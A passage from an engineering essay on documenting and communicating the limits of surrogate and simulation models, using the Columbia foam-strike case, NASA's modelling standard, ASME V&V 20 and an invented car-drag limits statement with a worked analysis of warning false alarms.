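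The engineers knew about the size limit and stressed it in their briefing on 24 January. But a slide reproduced by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", compares the foam's 1,920 cubic inches with the tests' 3 cubic inches only in its last line. A manager then summarised the 40-minute briefing for the mission's senior managers in a three-minute discussion, during which nobody asked a technical question. The manager called Crater the "official evaluation tool" and mentioned uncertainty about the foam's size, angle and point of impact, but did not say that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in Crater's tests.

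Knowing a model's limit helps only if the people making the decision are told about it and what it means for that decision. In this case, it meant that the engineers needed photographs of the wing to judge the damage reliably. They had asked for them, but managers wanted proof of a "mandatory" need, which was hard to provide without the photographs.

### What the standards require

NASA took the investigators' findings into account when it first wrote its modelling standard. The current version, the *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), requires developers to record a model's intended use at the start, including the decisions it will inform. When they finish, they must record its permissible uses, which also depend on its assumptions and on the domain where validation succeeded. Anyone proposing a new use must compare it with that record.

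NASA allows extrapolation, but engineers who go outside a model's permissible uses or validation domain must attach a warning to the results that gives the type of limit exceeded, the extent, and the likely consequences. The Crater slide gave the type and extent but not the consequences. Engineers must also repeat these warnings when they report to decision-makers, and describe the experience of the people who ran the model. The analyst who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about applying it to the foam.

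The standard defines the validation domain as the region where a model's results compare favourably with a "referent", which can be the real system or a higher-fidelity model. A team could therefore claim a validation domain for a surrogate that it had compared only with its simulator. The team should always name the referent to avoid misleading anyone.

The standard also includes assessments graded from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4, according to *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a guide by the company Validas. NASA sets no minimum level, but engineers must report any shortfall against the thresholds their project has chosen. In industry, SmartSE's *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025) proposes a qualitative credibility level as a link between simulation engineers and decision-makers. A level is quick to read, but users still need specific warnings, such as that a piece of debris is 400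 times too large.

A NASA project must follow the standard only if the project's or organisation's directives require it, and a contractor only as far as the contract specifies. NASA (2026) added guidance on artificial-intelligence models to the accompanying handbook, which is advisory.

The engineering society ASME publishes voluntary standards, which become binding through contracts or regulations. NASA cites one of them, V&V 10 for solid mechanics, as an example of the detailed guidance its own standard leaves out. V&V 20, for fluid dynamics and heat transfer, compares the difference between simulation and measurement with a combined uncertainty:

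u = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

The three terms are the uncertainties from the numerical solution, the simulator's inputs and the measurement. Suppose a simulator gives a drag coefficient of 0.291 and a wind tunnel gives 0.280, a difference of 110 counts. If the three uncertainties are 30, 10 and 14 counts, u is about 35 counts, so the error in the simulator's equations is roughly 110 ± 35 counts. This result applies only to the condition measured, and V&V 20 leaves accuracy between or beyond the measured conditions to engineering judgement.

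Under section 25.307 of the US airworthiness standards for large aeroplanes, a manufacturer can rely on structural analysis only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to run tests. The rule applies to certification, so companies can still use a surrogate to explore early designs.

### Recommendations for surrogates

Jakeman and colleagues urge journal editors to adopt their sixteen recommendations or similar ones, and funders to require verification and validation plans in proposals, but the recommendations are not binding. One is to specify separate domains for verification, calibration, validation and application. A team might calibrate a glacier model on the ice's surface speed, validate it on how the glacier's edge moved over the past decade, and then use it to predict ice loss by 2100. At each step the processes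 become more complex and the data scarcer, so passing the validation test does not by itself justify the final prediction.

They therefore ask modellers to estimate the uncertainty in the application domain from all sources. A Gaussian process's variance covers only one source, and reliably estimating the error in a pure machine-learning model's structure still needs a lot of research. Modellers may therefore have to state that the error is unknown beyond a certain point.

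Jakeman and colleagues recommend that developers record the fidelity, bias and noise of their training data, and estimate how using low-fidelity data affects the final result, such as the performance of an optimised design. They also want developers to document how they handled failed simulations, since leaving these out can make a surrogate overrate designs that the simulator cannot process, as in the WingBench wing searches.

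Kirsch and colleagues' credibility assessment of an airfoil surrogate shows why a limits statement should report errors against both the simulator and reality. Over most of the range, the surrogate's lift coefficient differed from wind-tunnel measurements by up to 20%. At a lift coefficient of 0.5, a 20% error would be 0.1, more than 160 times the typical error in cross-validation against the simulator. The surrogate's successful test at a new Reynolds number supports using it between the Reynolds numbers it was trained on, but not beyond them.

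### A one-page limits statement

The following statement is for an invented surrogate that predicts the drag of saloon cars.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Use it for | Choosing which cars to simulate next, and studying how spoiler angle and ride height affect drag |
| Do not use it for | Approving a final design or quoting the drag of a real car |
| Data source | 600 RANS simulations of saloons, all with the same solver, mesh settings and turbulence model |
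| Fidelity | The simulator's drag was 80 to 140 counts too high on nine cars measured in a wind tunnel |
| Variable ranges | Length 4.5 to 4.9 m, ride height 120 to 160 mm, spoiler angle 0 to 12° |
| Fixed conditions | 30 m/s, no crosswind, rotating wheels, open rims |
| Error against the simulator, spoiler at 0 to 8° | 90% of held-out cars within 24 counts |
| Error against the simulator, spoiler above 8° and up to 12° | 90% of held-out cars within 60 counts, because the air sometimes separates |
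| Error for top-ranked cars | 90% of audited cars within 35 counts of the simulator |
| Warning threshold | Any variable out of range, any fixed condition changed, or a distance score above the 99th percentile of the training cars |
| When a warning appears | Simulate the car before ranking it. Only the chief aerodynamicist can waive this, with a written reason |
| Expires | When anyone retrains the surrogate, or changes the simulator or the way new designs are generated |

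The statement lists the model's uses first because a manager may read no further. It splits the errors by region because a single average would hide the larger errors at steep spoiler angles. It gives a separate error figure for top-ranked cars because selection favours designs that the surrogate overrates. The statement expires when the model is retrained because two fits of the same model can overrate very different designs, even when their average errors are similar. NASA similarly requires guidance on when a model becomes obsolete, meaning that changes to the real system have invalidated it.

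The waiver rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to skip the simulation. During Columbia's flight, by contrast, the engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe.

Users will not reread the model's stated limits before every prediction, so the software should attach any warning to the predicted number, including in exported spreadsheets. Suppose an engineer enters a spoiler angle of 15° and the surrogate predicts a saving of 40 counts. A useful warning would read: "Spoiler angle is 3° beyond the data. The predicted saving may not exist. Simulate this car before ranking it." This identifies the limit, how far the input exceeds it, what could be wrong with the prediction and what to do next. "Warning: extrapolation" gives at most the type of limit.

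### Warnings and false alarms

Columbia's engineers had reason to distrust an alarming result, since Crater was known to overpredict damage. Managers had also seen foam hit earlier flights without disaster, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they had gradually grown used to it. The case shows how a history of apparent false alarms can make a real one easier to dismiss, although a single case that investigators reconstructed after a disaster cannot show how often people ignore warnings.

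False alarms are hard to avoid. Suppose a surrogate makes 1,000 predictions, 20 of them with large errors. The engineer can choose a sensitive warning that catches 90% of the large errors (18) but also flags 5% of the good predictions (49), or a stricter one that catches 70% of the large errors (14) and flags 1% of the good predictions (about 10).

| | Sensitive warning | Stricter warning |
|---|---|---|
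| Large errors caught | 18 | 14 |
| False alarms | 49 | 10 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 27% | 58% |

Simulating every design flagged by the sensitive warning takes 43 more simulations than simulating those flagged by the stricter one, and catches four more errors, or about 11 simulations per extra error. That is worthwhile if acting on a bad prediction would cost more than running 11 simulations. But if nearly three quarters of the warnings are false, the engineers may start to skip some. If they check a random half of the designs flagged by the sensitive warning, they will catch about nine errors, fewer than by checking every design flagged by the stricter one. The sensitive warning catches more errors only if they check at least 78% of the designs it flags.

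Ben Braiek and colleagues' aircraft monitor gave a larger share of correct warnings than either of these invented ones, but it was tested on sampled designs rather than designs from an optimizer. In Lei and colleagues' study, nearly all the airfoils from optimization runs exceeded the distance threshold. A warning that appears on almost every candidate doesn't help the engineer choose between them. A single warning that the whole search has left the training data is more useful. The engineer can then simulate a sample of the candidates and retrain the surrogate.

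The team should also record what the simulator returned for each flagged design, so that users can see how often the warnings were right. It should state the range of designs that the record covers. Crater's record of overpredicting damage, for example, covered only projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches.
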